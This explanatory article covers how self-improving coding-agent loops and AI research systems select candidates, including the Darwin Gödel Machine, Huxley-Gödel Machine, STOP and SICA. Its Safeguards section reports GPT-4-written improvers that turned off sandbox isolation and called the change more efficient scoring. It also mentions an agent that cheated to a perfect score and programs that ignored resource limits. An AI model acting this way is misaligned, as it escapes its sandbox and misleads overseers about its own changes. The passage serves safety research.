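The archive did better than two simpler rules in the researchers' own comparison. The best agent reached 50.0% on SWE-bench with the archive, 39.7% when the loop always modified the best agent so far, and 23.0% when it always modified the newest usable one. The order was the same on Polyglot, at 38.0%, 30.0% and 14.0%. Three Polyglot runs with the archive averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the lead over 30.0% probably did not come from one lucky run. But the SWE-bench run with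 the archive cost more than twice as much as the run that kept only the newest agent, and the comparison did not include choosing parents at random, the natural baseline for any elaborate rule.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the selection rule. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on that system and extends self-modification to the procedures that produce further improvements.

### Binary tournaments, knockouts and round robins

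A loop can also select candidates by direct comparison. In evolutionary search, a binary tournament draws two candidates at random and makes the better one a parent. If the population has $N$ candidates, the one ranked $r$ becomes the parent with probability:

$$\frac{2(N-r)}{N(N-1)}$$

If a tournament draws two of ten candidates at random and selects the one with the higher score, the best candidate has a 20% chance of being selected, the fifth an 11% chance and the last none. Drawing four candidates raises the best one's chance to 40%, so larger tournaments favor high scorers more strongly. Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so they don't need constants like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula. Promptbreeder used binary tournaments in which a changed copy of the winner replaced the loser.

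Tournaments are most useful when no test can score each candidate separately. A language model may be unable to grade research ideas consistently on a scale from 1 to 10 but still be able to pick the better of two.

A knockout tournament finds a winner with the fewest comparisons. Each match eliminates one entrant, so $n$ entrants need $n-1$ matches. A round robin, in which every entrant plays every other, needs $n(n-1)/2$.

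The weakness of a knockout is that a single wrong judgment can eliminate the best entrant. With 16 entrants, the best one has to win four matches in a row. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the chance of this is:

$$0.8^4 = 0.41$$

Making each match best-of-three raises the best entrant's chance of winning the knockout. The better entrant wins a match if the judge is right at least twice, which has probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, so the best entrant wins the knockout with probability $0.896^4 = 0.64$. If each match stops as soon as one side has two wins, the whole knockout takes about 35 comparisons on average instead of 15.

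| Entrants | Knockout matches | Best entrant wins | Best entrant wins, best of three | Round-robin matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 41% | 64% | 120 |
| 64 | 63 | 26% | 52% | 2,016 |
| 256 | 255 | 17% | 42% | 32,640 |

A round robin is an inefficient way to find the single best entrant. With 16 entrants and the same judge, it takes 120 comparisons and still puts the best one first less than half of the time, because several others can easily finish with as many wins. Real judges do better when entrants differ greatly, since most of their mistakes occur in close matches. The main advantage of a round robin is that it ranks every entrant, so a loop can keep the top four or five as parents and a single mistake rarely eliminates a good candidate.

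Some methods produce a rough ranking with less computation. In *EvoSci* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, a model compares ideas in pairs over five rounds, and the ideas are ranked by their number of wins. With 16 ideas, this would take 40 comparisons, but each idea could only have between zero and five wins, so many would be tied.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn any set of pairwise results into a single scale. The entrants do not all have to meet, and new ones can join at any time. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is:

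$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's new rating is:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against one rated 1300, and $K$ is 32. Its expected result is $1/(1+10^{0.25}) = 0.36$. If it wins, its rating rises by $32 \times 0.64 = 20.5$ points to 1220.5, and its opponent's drops to 1279.5. If it loses, its rating drops by only 11.5 points, and its opponent's rises by the same amount.

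Elo ratings show how consistently the judge prefers one entrant to another. If it prefers one entrant 80% of the time, the gap between their ratings is about 240 points. With 100 entrants and ten matches each, the ratings take 500 comparisons, about a tenth of a full round robin. A large $K$ lets good newcomers rise quickly but makes every rating fluctuate more.

### How Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

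Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system from Google that uses Elo ratings to search for scientific hypotheses. A scientist states a research goal, and several agents based on Gemini 2.0 write, review and revise possible answers. A ranking agent runs the tournament:

1. Each new hypothesis enters with a rating of 1200.
2. The ranking agent tends to match similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and highly rated ones.
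3. Highly rated hypotheses meet in a simulated scientific debate with several turns, and the others get a cheaper comparison in a single turn.
4. The agent decides which hypothesis is better, and the ratings change.
5. Another agent writes new versions of the leaders, sometimes by combining several of them. These versions enter as additional candidates and have to win their own matches, so a bad revision cannot replace a good original.

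Another agent looks for recurring criticisms in the debates and adds them to the other agents' prompts, so the tournament affects what the system proposes as well as what it keeps. Scientists can enter their own hypotheses, and they make the final choice.

Across 203 research goals, the best rating and the average rating of the top ten both rose as the system did more work. This shows that the system's own judge rated later hypotheses higher than earlier ones, but Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

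Human judgments gave weaker support. Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36. If there were no ties, the other three together averaged 2.55, a very small difference for 11 goals.

Laboratory tests supported some of the winning hypotheses. The researchers tested five of 30 highly ranked proposals to use existing drugs against a form of leukemia, and three of the five drugs inhibited the cancer cells. In a separate search for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer, one of three worked. But experts picked all of these drugs from the top of the list, so the tests do not show whether lower-ranked drugs would have done worse.

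*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, gives the tournament a smaller role, using it only to choose which hypotheses to test. A model compares hypotheses on four criteria, including novelty and relevance to the goal. In each round, the system tests only the four hypotheses with the highest Elo ratings, using patient data to determine whether they hold.

### Biased judges and circular preferences

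Repeated matches reduce random mistakes, but they cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out that debates, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents are all forms of one model grading another.

Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias matters in a tournament where the same model writes some of the entries and judges all of them. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher Elo ratings than the best guesses of human experts, but the judge and the author were both based on Gemini. The evidence that Co-Scientist's output is better than other models' is stronger, because two judges from OpenAI also preferred it. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution,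 though different models may favor the same style.

Another bias is that some judges tend to favor whichever candidate appears first in the prompt. A loop can run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the two runs pick different winners. In Co-Scientist, using a debate reduced this bias compared with simply asking for a choice, and made the ranking of good hypotheses more accurate.

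A judge's preferences can also be circular. It may prefer hypothesis A to B because A is more original, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C is more detailed. In a knockout, the hypothesis that sits out the first match then wins. If A meets B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. In a round robin, each would have one win, which at least reveals the cycle. Elo ratings put all hypotheses on a single scale, so they would eventually give the three about the same rating and predict even matches, although every match has a clear favorite.

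Circles also arise by chance. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the judge is right 80% of the time in each match. The three results form a circle with probability:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

A single circle is therefore weak evidence that the judge is unreliable. If the circle persists when the developer repeats the matches, the judge is probably applying different standards to different pairs. The developer can then ask for a separate judgment on each criterion and decide in advance how much each counts.

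### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging agents by their descendants

In a scaffold loop where agents rewrite their own code, a parent's score may be a poor predictor of its children's value. A change to the way an agent edits files might add nothing to its benchmark score but make every later change more reliable. When choosing parents, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses the number of children an agent has, but not how well those children did.

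Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, proposed to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Let $T$ be the current tree of agents, $T_B$ the tree when the budget runs out, and $C(T_B, a)$ the clade of agent $a$ in that final tree. If $U$ is an agent's true score, the value of $a$ is its "clade-metaproductivity":

$$\text{CMP}(T,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,a)} U(a')\right]$$

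This is the score that the best member of the clade can be expected to reach by the end of the run. It depends on agents that do not exist yet, so the system estimates it from the results so far. It adds up all the successes $n_s^C$ and failures $n_f^C$ in the clade:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n_s^C(a)}{n_s^C(a)+n_f^C(a)}$$

For example, suppose agent A has solved 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children have solved 12 of 30 and 9 of 30. Agent B has solved 24 of 60, and its two children have solved 18 of 30 and 21 of 30. A and its children form a clade with 51 successes in 120 attempts, an estimate of 0.43. B's clade has 63 successes in 120 attempts, an estimate of 0.53. B is therefore the better parent by this measure, even though A's own score is higher.

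The estimate is an average, although the quantity it estimates is defined as a maximum. Wang and colleagues reduce the difference by running more tests on strong agents, so that those agents' results count for more in the average.

The search repeats the following steps, each of which creates one agent or runs one task:

1. **Decide whether to create or test.** If $N$ is the number of task attempts so far, the system creates a new agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of existing agents. Otherwise it tests an existing one. This allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and 55 after 800.
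2. **To create an agent, choose a parent by its clade.** For every agent, the system draws a random number from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\tau(1+n_s^C),\, \tau(1+n_f^C))$. The agent with the highest number becomes the parent and rewrites its own code.
3. **To run a test, choose an agent by its own record.** The system makes the same kind of draw from each agent's own successes and failures. The agent with the highest number attempts one more task, and the result also counts towards the clades of all its ancestors.
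4. **Return a winner.** When the budget runs out, the system returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its true score.

Statisticians call the random draws Thompson sampling. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the system to select it. An agent with many results gets draws close to its average. With $\tau = 1$, B's draw would be higher than A's about 94% of the time. The system sets $\tau$ to the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so $\tau$ reaches 2 when half the budget has been used. B's draw would then be higher about 99% of the time, and the search concentrates on the clades with the best results.

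Testing agents one task at a time also avoids wasting evaluations on weak ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on at least ten tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine can switch to another agent after a few failures.

The name refers to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true clade-metaproductivity could reproduce the Gödel Machine's decisions, assuming, among other things, that proofs use no resources and that the goal depends only on the final agent. The proof does not cover a system that must estimate clade-metaproductivity.

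### Evidence for the clade rule

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's score predicts how well its descendants will perform. After each run ended, they compared each agent's score with that of its best descendant, both for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always modifies its best version so far. For their own system, they tested the clade estimate instead, excluding the agent itself and the branch that contained its best descendant.

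| Predictor of the best descendant's score | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score thus accounted for between 8% and 20% of the variation in how well its best descendant did. Noise in the scores explains some of this weakness, because it lowers any correlation. The advantage of the clade estimate is also less certain than it appears in the table, where agents with more test results get more weight. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlations were 0.51 for the clade estimate and 0.44 and 0.41 for the two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also creates more descendants in clades it rates highly, which by itself makes a high best score more likely there.

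In the main comparison, all three systems started from the same agent and could make up to 800 task attempts.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Repeated errors after 360 attempts | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

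The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which chance could easily produce. The difference in computing time is much larger, but part of it comes from running many steps in parallel without waiting for the slowest, which could also be done with other selection rules. The experiments on all three systems cost about $5,000 in total.

A longer run with 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, the improved agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people. The search therefore also improved performance on unused tasks, but by about 5 points instead of 8.

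*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports an outside test with 12 runs of each method and a final measurement on held-out tasks. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

| Way of choosing what to build on | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scaffold | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
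| Parent's own score | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel rule | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Prediction from the parent's score and the text of the change | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

The clade rule beat the parent's own score in all four cases, by 0.9 to 3.6 points, but single runs of either method typically varied by 2 to 5 points. The comparison also favored the clade rule. Every method made the same number of task attempts, but the two methods that predict a candidate's value used most of theirs to prepare the prediction and then added only 24 agents to the search, compared with 144 or 176 for the Huxley-Gödel rule. Even so, the method whose prediction also used the text of the change had the highest average in every case, so information about the change may be as useful as a record of descendants.

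The records given to the proposer may matter more than the rule for picking a parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept the clade rule but let the proposer compare an agent's records on several tasks, or the records of two lineages on the same task. It also gave extra weight to tasks that earlier agents had failed. After 200 attempts, the method scored 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.2% on a Polyglot subset, compared with 73.3% and 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Polyglot gap is four times as large as the one between the Huxley-Gödel and Darwin Gödel Machines, although it comes from very few runs. The Huxley-Gödel agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the initial agent's 16.7%, so its gains did not always carry over to harder tasks.

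Later systems have adopted the clade rule all the same. Iacob and colleagues use it to choose parents in the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

### Matching the rule to the evaluator and budget

The best choice depends on how noisy the evaluator is and how many candidates the loop can afford.

| Evaluator | A few dozen candidates | Hundreds of candidates or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact score, such as a program's result on a fixed problem | Keep the best | Islands or a grid |
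| Noisy benchmark average | Keep the best, with a margin and retests | Archive, with parents chosen by score or clade |
| Model as judge | Knockout with repeated matches | Elo ratings, then a real test of the leaders |

With an exact score, hill climbing always keeps the better version, so a developer can start there and add islands only when progress stops. With a noisy benchmark and a small budget, retesting two or three good scaffolds is usually a better use of attempts than exploring many lineages. The clade rule, which combines an agent's results with those of its descendants, adds little in a short run because most agents have no descendants yet. It becomes more useful when each attempt is expensive and the run is long enough for some lineages to outperform others.

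When a model judges the candidates, the budget should include a test that does not depend on that model's judgment, even if only a few finalists can be tested. For research ideas, the test may be an experiment or an analysis of existing data, as in CytoCoScientist, and for written work it may be a blind review by experts.

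## A full run: coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is one of the best-documented scaffold loops. Zhang and colleagues published its code and the models' complete output logs, and their paper reprints the changes that led to the best agents. They presented the system at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The loop evolves coding agents that each edit their own code. Meta Agent Search, by contrast, uses a fixed proposer to write agents for other tasks. Editing an agent is a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on a coding benchmark will also be better at improving itself.

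### One round, step by step

The initial agent consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands in a terminal. The other views and creates files, but it can change an existing file only by overwriting all of it, so the model has to rewrite a whole 2,000-line file to correct one line. The researchers kept this agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

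Each round then produces one new agent:

1. The loop draws a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed. It also receives the failed repair, the official tests and their results.
3. o1 lists possible improvements and picks one. Its instructions ask for a general improvement, such as a better tool, and rule out anything specific to one project. It describes the feature in a problem report, the same format as a SWE-bench task.
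4. The parent receives this report and edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
5. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If its code doesn't run, or it can no longer edit files, the loop discards it.
6. An agent that passes this check attempts more tasks in stages. It enters the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues used o1, rather than the agent itself, to diagnose the agent's failures because o1 reasoned better than the other models available. They see no fundamental obstacle to an agent doing this alone. Showing o1 the official tests is risky because it could propose a feature that contains the answers. The researchers checked the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

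On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both edits the agents and attempts the tasks. On Polyglot, it edits the agents, but the cheaper o3-mini attempts the exercises.

### What the loop changed

Six changes turned the initial agent into the best one on SWE-bench:

1. The agent checks that its repair is not empty and does not only change test files. If the check fails, it tries again, with at most three attempts.
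2. The editing tool can show selected lines of a file.
3. The tool replaces an exact piece of text and no longer overwrites the whole file. It refuses if the text occurs more than once.
4. When the conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarizes the older messages and continues.
5. The agent writes up to three repairs, runs the project's existing tests on each and has a model help choose the best.
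6. Each new attempt includes the earlier repairs and their test results. The model now chooses only between repairs that tie for the best test score.

The best Polyglot agent ended up with a similar design. It makes up to three attempts, passes the test results from one to the next, and has an editing tool that can replace text, insert lines and undo a change.

Making several attempts is a form of test-time scaling, so part of the gain comes from using more computation per task. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the initial one, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They do not report the initial agent's score with three attempts and the same method of choosing between them.

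The details of a change mattered as much as the idea behind it. Agents 6 and 24 both came from attempts to make editing more precise. Agent 6 kept the old overwrite command and added options for changing single lines or words. It scored 23.3%. Agent 24 introduced the exact-replacement command in the list above. It scored 40.5%, and many later agents descended from it. The editing command may not explain the whole difference, because agent 24's parent could already view selected lines.

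The best agent's lineage also includes the two dips in score, in rounds 4 and 56, that hill climbing would have rejected.

### Scores, repeats and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people and running on the same model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The loop brought a very basic agent up to the level of a good human-designed one. The best commercial agents of the time still scored higher.

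The SWE-bench score comes from a single run and was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. Luck in selection could account for a few points of the gain, but is very unlikely to account for 30.

Polyglot is a better check because only some of its 225 exercises guided the search. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% (32 exercises) to 30.7% (69 exercises). The best agent had solved 19 of the 50 exercises in the main search set. If it again solved 19 of those on the full benchmark, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 29%. The same calculation gives 14% for the initial agent, so the score roughly doubled outside the main search set too. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times with similar results, but they report the full-benchmark score for only one agent.

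One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went to testing. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 of 80 new agents that could still edit code on 60 tasks each would have cost about $14,000. Running an agent on 60 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini cost only $5.

### Removing self-modification or the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran two reduced versions of the system to find out which parts matter. In one, the initial agent wrote every change, even when the parent had better tools. The other kept no archive and always modified the newest agent that could still edit code.

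| Version | Agent that writes the change | SWE-bench | Polyglot search set | New agents able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed proposer | The initial agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | The newest usable agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Without the archive, the loop made almost no progress. A bad change stayed in place, and every later agent had to build on it.

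With the fixed proposer, scores rose early and then leveled off. This fits the idea that improved agents are better at making further improvements, as does the larger share of new agents that could still edit code. But the researchers report only one run of each reduced version. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench is 22 tasks out of 200. The limited number of tasks alone gives it a standard error of about 5 points, and results may vary by more than that between searches.

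The full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while each reduced version cost about $10,000. The full system produced 41 usable agents, compared with 26 from the fixed proposer. This difference may be a benefit of self-modification, but the fixed proposer could have tried more candidates with another $12,000.

### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

To check whether the loop had only exploited quirks of one model or benchmark, Zhang and colleagues changed the model inside the finished agents or gave them the other benchmark. If it had, the agents' improvement should disappear after the change.

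| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
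| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well to another benchmark and a newer model. On Polyglot, it scored close to the 30.7% of the agent that had evolved there. It also scored higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older model used in the search. The initial agent scored no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that its crude tools limited the newer model. Much of the gain may therefore have come from removing that limit.

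The Polyglot agent transferred poorly. With the two Claude models, it solved only about three more exercises out of 225. Its gain of 4.5 points on SWE-bench could also be due to chance, since even with 200 tasks the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models, but only the SWE-bench agent's results give much support for this. All six comparisons depend on two evolved agents.

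For the test across programming languages, the researchers ran a search using only Python exercises from Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly worse in the other languages than one evolved on all of them, but still far better than the initial agent.

### STOP: a program that improves programs

The idea of applying an improvement procedure to itself predates the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the improver is also a program, it can take its own code as input.

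To do this, the system needs a score for improvers. Suppose there are $n$ tasks, each with an initial program $s_i$ and a scoring function $u_i$. If $L$ is the language model, the score of an improver $I$ is the average score of the programs it produces:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{u_1(I(u_1,s_1,L)) + \dots + u_n(I(u_n,s_n,L))}{n}$$

Each round then uses the current improver to write the next one:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

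The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten binary digits. Each string's label depends on whether a hidden subset of its digits contains an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. Across five runs with GPT-4, average accuracy on unseen puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

The researchers then tried one of the better improvers on five other problems without further changes. It beat the original improver on all of them, by 1.5 to 54 points. The largest gain was on a logic problem, where the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%.

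GPT-4 wrote various search methods into the improvers. Some kept several of the best solutions and developed each further, while others combined solutions or worked on one function at a time. The model's training data ended in 2021, before researchers had published most methods of this kind for language models.

Weaker models could not sustain the process. Average performance fell with both GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, and only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. STOP keeps a single improver, so a bad rewrite also damages the program that writes the next version, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an earlier agent in its archive.

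Zelikman and colleagues say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also do not consider its scaffolds better than those designed by experts.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to an agent that works on whole software projects. Their system, SICA, stores earlier versions and their results, but always uses the best version so far as both the code to improve and the agent that improves it. That agent reads the stored results, picks an improvement and adds it to its own code.

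"Best" here includes speed and cost. If $p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ the cost in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds, the value of an attempt is:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

The system stops any attempt still running after 300 seconds and halves its value. A correct repair that costs $2 and takes 150 seconds is worth 0.83. A correct repair at the same cost is worth 0.35 if the agent is still running at the time limit. A failed attempt that costs 50 cents and ends after 30 seconds is worth 0.46. The formula can therefore give a higher value to an agent that gives up early than to one that solves hard problems slowly.

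SICA started with more than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, including separate agents for coding and reasoning, but it too could change a file only by overwriting it. In one run of 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from 65% to 71% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The agent added more precise editing tools and, in round 9, a tool that finds where a Python project defines a given name. These changes resemble those in the Darwin Gödel Machine's lineage.

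The SWE-bench score fell from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 53% may be partly luck, although the next version scored 51%. Robeyns and colleagues add that the time limit probably kept the starting score below what the model could achieve. Much of the early gain came from faster editing, which would matter less in an ordinary SWE-bench test.

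The loop achieved very little on mathematics and science questions. The agent often passed the question straight to o3-mini, which already did well alone. The researchers suspect that added reasoning steps sometimes disrupted o3-mini's own reasoning. They also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first suggestion could lead to a series of similar ones.

### What current models reach with plain scaffolds

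The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and current models score far higher without an evolved scaffold. Vals AI runs *SWE-bench Verified* with mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop whose only tool runs terminal commands. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.0% at about four cents per task, compared with almost six dollars in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores have nearly reached the maximum.

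Some of this progress reflects memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning its tasks and solutions have entered models' training data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and its own GPT-5.2, had memorized some of the official fixes. But OpenAI also reports that leading models' pass rate on the harder SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

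On Polyglot, Aider (2024) listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 45.3% when the benchmark launched. OpenAI reported 88% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, still listed that as the highest score in June 2026. These figures are not comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, because models on the public ranking get a second attempt after seeing the test errors (Epoch AI, *Aider Polyglot*), while Zhang and colleagues counted only the first. The second attempt can raise scores substantially. One pair of models that Aider tested in January 2025 solved 27.1% of the exercises on the first attempt and 64.0% by the second.

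A plain scaffold can also perform about as well as an evolved one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's longest search produced an agent that scored 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini. Vals AI measured 60.8% for the same model in the plain scaffold mini-SWE-agent, although the settings may have differed. Zhang and colleagues expect newer models to need simpler scaffolds on existing coding benchmarks, but argue that advanced tools and external memory will remain important for more complex work.

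### Safeguards

A loop that runs code written by a model can do damage even if the model has no harmful aim. A faulty agent might delete files or start a process that never ends. Zhang and colleagues warn users of their published code about this risk. Their own experiments used several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Isolated environments for all editing and testing | Damage to the host computer |
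| Strict time limits | Endless loops and excessive use of computing resources |
| Limited internet access | Unwanted contact with outside systems |
| Permission to edit only the agent's own Python code | Changes to the archive or the rule for choosing parents |
| A readable record of every change and score | Harmful changes that go unnoticed or are hard to undo |
| No use of the evolved agents in real software projects | Faults that reach other people's software |

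The record is useful only if someone checks it. In the experiment on invented tool use, it revealed the cheating only after the agent had earned a perfect score. Sakana AI says that preventing such cheating needs more work.

SICA also has an overseer, a language model that checks the running agents every 30 seconds by default. It can message an agent that is repeating itself or has drifted from the task, and in serious cases it can stop the agent. People can follow every step on a web page. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that a version would have to pass them before it could write the next one.

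STOP shows why the limits must be outside the code that the model can edit. Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-4 an improver with a setting that ran programs in isolation, and asked for 10,000 improved versions. A simple text search found signs that 0.42% of them bypassed the isolation. In one example, the model turned the setting off and described the change as a more efficient way of scoring. An explicit warning did not reduce the rate. At the same rate, a run with 80 candidates would have a 29% chance of producing at least one such program.

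Selection can then make the problem worse. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on model calls and other resources, most programs obeyed them at first. But the programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the improver selected them.

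## Checking whether the gain is real: matched budgets and unseen tasks

A loop can return an agent with a much higher score even if the new scaffold is no better than the original. The new scaffold may make more attempts at each task, which the original could have done too. It may also contain facts about the search tasks that don't help on other tasks. Researchers need a separate control for each possibility.

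A matched budget controls for extra attempts. In the example of the 50 broken projects, suppose the new scaffold repairs 26 projects instead of 20, but makes three attempts at each. If the original scaffold repairs 25 when it also gets three attempts, the loop contributed only one repair. A held-out set controls for memorized facts. If both scaffolds repair 20 of 50 new projects, the earlier gain applied only to the search tasks.

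A fair budget includes the cost of the search as well as the cost of running the finished agent. Suppose a search used $B$ attempts, and the finished agent makes $a$ attempts at each of $N$ later tasks. With the same total, the original scaffold could make this many attempts per task:

$$k = a + \frac{B}{N}$$

The ten-round search described at the start used 1,550 attempts. If the agent only works on 50 tasks, the original scaffold could have made 31 more attempts at each with that budget. If it works on 10,000 tasks, the search adds only about a sixth of an attempt per task. A search is therefore worth running only if people reuse the scaffold many times and it works on new tasks.

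### Two simple baselines for program search

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system from Sakana AI that evolves programs much as AlphaEvolve does. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes three ways the system saves computation. It chooses parents by their scores and number of children, and it relies more on the language models that have recently produced large improvements. It also compares each new program with earlier ones before testing it, and can reject near-copies. One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result after only 150 programs.

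Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such machinery is necessary. They compared it with two much simpler methods:

- **Random sampling** gives a model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program.
- **Sequential sampling** generates 20 programs, then shows the model three randomly chosen ones that ran successfully and asks for 20 more. After ten generations it starts again from nothing.

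Neither method favors high-scoring programs during the search. Scores matter only at the end, when the method returns its best program.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. The researchers adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favor, and Lange helped with its runs. The arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

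| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (↓) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
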